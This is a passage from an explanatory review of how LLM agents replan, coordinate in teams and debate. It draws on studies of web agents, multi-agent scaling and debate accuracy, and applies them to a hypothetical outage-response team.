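A new plan can use what an agent learned while the old one was failing. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, the study of website tasks described earlier, an agent had one chance to replan after a step repeatedly failed. It could continue from its last successful step or write a new plan. With this chance to replan, GPT-5 nano completed more steps and more tasks, whether it planned in ordinary language or a formal planning language. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved very little.

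Even with plans based on human experts' annotations, the models failed most tasks. GPT-5 nano succeeded on 36.4%, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 17.3%. About a third of GPT-5 nano's actions had no effect on the page. An outage team could have a similar problem if it identified the network fault correctly but the repair agent kept entering commands that did nothing.

The study doesn't show how much of the gain came from the new plan, because replanning also gave the agent another chance to act, and no comparison group retried with its old plan. GPT-5 nano judged both whether a step had failed, which could trigger replanning, and whether the whole task had succeeded. The researchers checked some of its judgments by hand, but its errors could still have affected both when the agent replanned and the final score.

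### Teams and single agents on a similar budget

The studies so far each tested one design. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design. They kept the tools and prompts the same and matched the maximum number of reasoning rounds. On average, teams performed 0.3% worse than a single agent, but the results varied widely.

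The largest gain was on financial analysis, where a team with a central orchestrator succeeded 63.1% of the time and a single agent 34.9%. The team's agents could research news, company filings and business operations at the same time. The largest loss was on PlanCraft, a set of crafting tasks from the game Minecraft. A single agent succeeded on 56.8% of these tasks and a team of independent agents on 17.0%. In one of the paper's examples, a team with a central orchestrator had separate agents look up a recipe, check the inventory and craft the item, although a single agent could do everything in three short steps.

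During an outage, separate agents can read the database and network logs at the same time, but switching to a standby database takes several steps, each depending on the one before. The orchestrator might therefore do best to split the investigation among several agents and give the repair to one.

The study also reports an "error amplification" factor for each design:

| Design | Error amplification |
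|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 |
| Central orchestrator | 4.4 |
| Central orchestrator plus messages between agents | 5.1 |
| Agents discuss without an orchestrator | 7.8 |
| Independent agents, outputs joined without comparison | 17.2 |

The last figure is an estimate, based on the agents' logs, of the extra work that coordination failures caused. It does not mean that independent agents were wrong 17 times as often. They succeeded on 37.0% of tasks overall, and single agents on 46.6%, so independent agents failed about 1.2 times as often. After Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, such as efficiency, the amplification factor no longer helped predict performance.

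*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites these factors alongside a formula for the benefit of a central checker. In the formula, n agents work on separate subtasks, each agent makes an error with probability p, and the checker catches a share d of the errors. The team fails if any error survives:

probability of failure = 1 − (1 − p × (1 − d))^n

With four agents, a 10% error rate and no checker, the team fails 34% of the time, 3.4 times as often as one agent on one subtask. Under these assumptions, this ratio cannot exceed the number of agents. The teams in the scaling study had at most four agents, which is another reason not to treat 17.2 as a ratio of failure rates.

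A checker that catches half the errors lowers the failure rate to 19%, but the formula leaves out the checker's mistakes. If the checker also spoils 5% of correct results, the failure rate is 33% and nearly all the benefit is lost. A central orchestrator can protect the outage team only if it rarely overturns correct results.

The scaling study is only indirect evidence about revision, because it varied how agents communicated but not whether they could withdraw a decision. Computation was also imperfectly matched, since coordination added 58% to 515% overhead. Still, the single-agent baseline makes the study a useful check on claims that a more elaborate team will be more reliable.

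Adding agents also tended to reduce performance once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of a set of tasks. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and newer models will pass that threshold on more sets of tasks. The threshold is only a rough guide because the statistical model behind it explained just 37% of the variation in results held back for testing.

### Discussion without new evidence

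If agents only exchange opinions, they may spoil as many answers as they correct. *Debate or Vote* (2025) describes debate as a martingale, in which the expected share of agents with the right answer after the next round equals the current share.

The paper followed Qwen2.5-7B agents through five rounds of debate on seven benchmarks. On four of them, average accuracy changed by about one percentage point or less. On the other three, it fell from 54.0% to 49.4% for arithmetic, from 77.4% to 72.9% for school mathematics, and from 49.4% to 40.5% for formal logic. These drops are larger than the martingale model predicts. In a more direct test, the researchers repeated the next round of a formal logic debate five times, and the average accuracy was close to the accuracy before that round.

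The figures describe the average agent, and a vote can be more accurate than the average agent. If three agents are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. The team can get this benefit by voting on the first answers, without a debate.

The outage shows why a test can do what discussion can't. If the orchestrator simply blames the database, it will be right 70% of the time. With the figures used earlier, the test for dropped connections points to the correct cause in 80% of network faults and 80% of database faults, so an orchestrator that follows the result will be right 80% of the time:

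0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.80

Another hour of discussion about the original alerts has no comparable source of improvement, unless an agent spots something that the others misunderstood.

This difference explains much of why the studies disagree. ReAgent could return to its sources, and the web agents wrote their second plans after exploring the site. DeepRewind, which improved recall by 3.6 points, could search for more evidence when it blocked a commitment. On StreamBench, rolling back helped the agent act on a user's new instructions. Agents in an ordinary debate usually have only each other's messages.

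Access to new facts can't be the whole explanation, because interruptible debate and trained restarts both improved results without them. In the debates where two agents started with the right answer, the agents' average accuracy rose from 67% to roughly 72%. One possible reason is that both methods remove misleading text before a model can build on it. Another is that a model can sometimes recognise a sound argument it failed to produce itself, as in the logic puzzles where a second look removed most of the errors.

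New evidence doesn't guarantee a benefit either, since agents often have it in their context and don't use it. A direct test would give two identical teams the same number of extra calls, with one team using them to discuss its diagnosis and the other to take new measurements. None of these studies made that comparison. Until someone does, the outage team has better reason to use its next few calls to test the network than to hold another round of debate.
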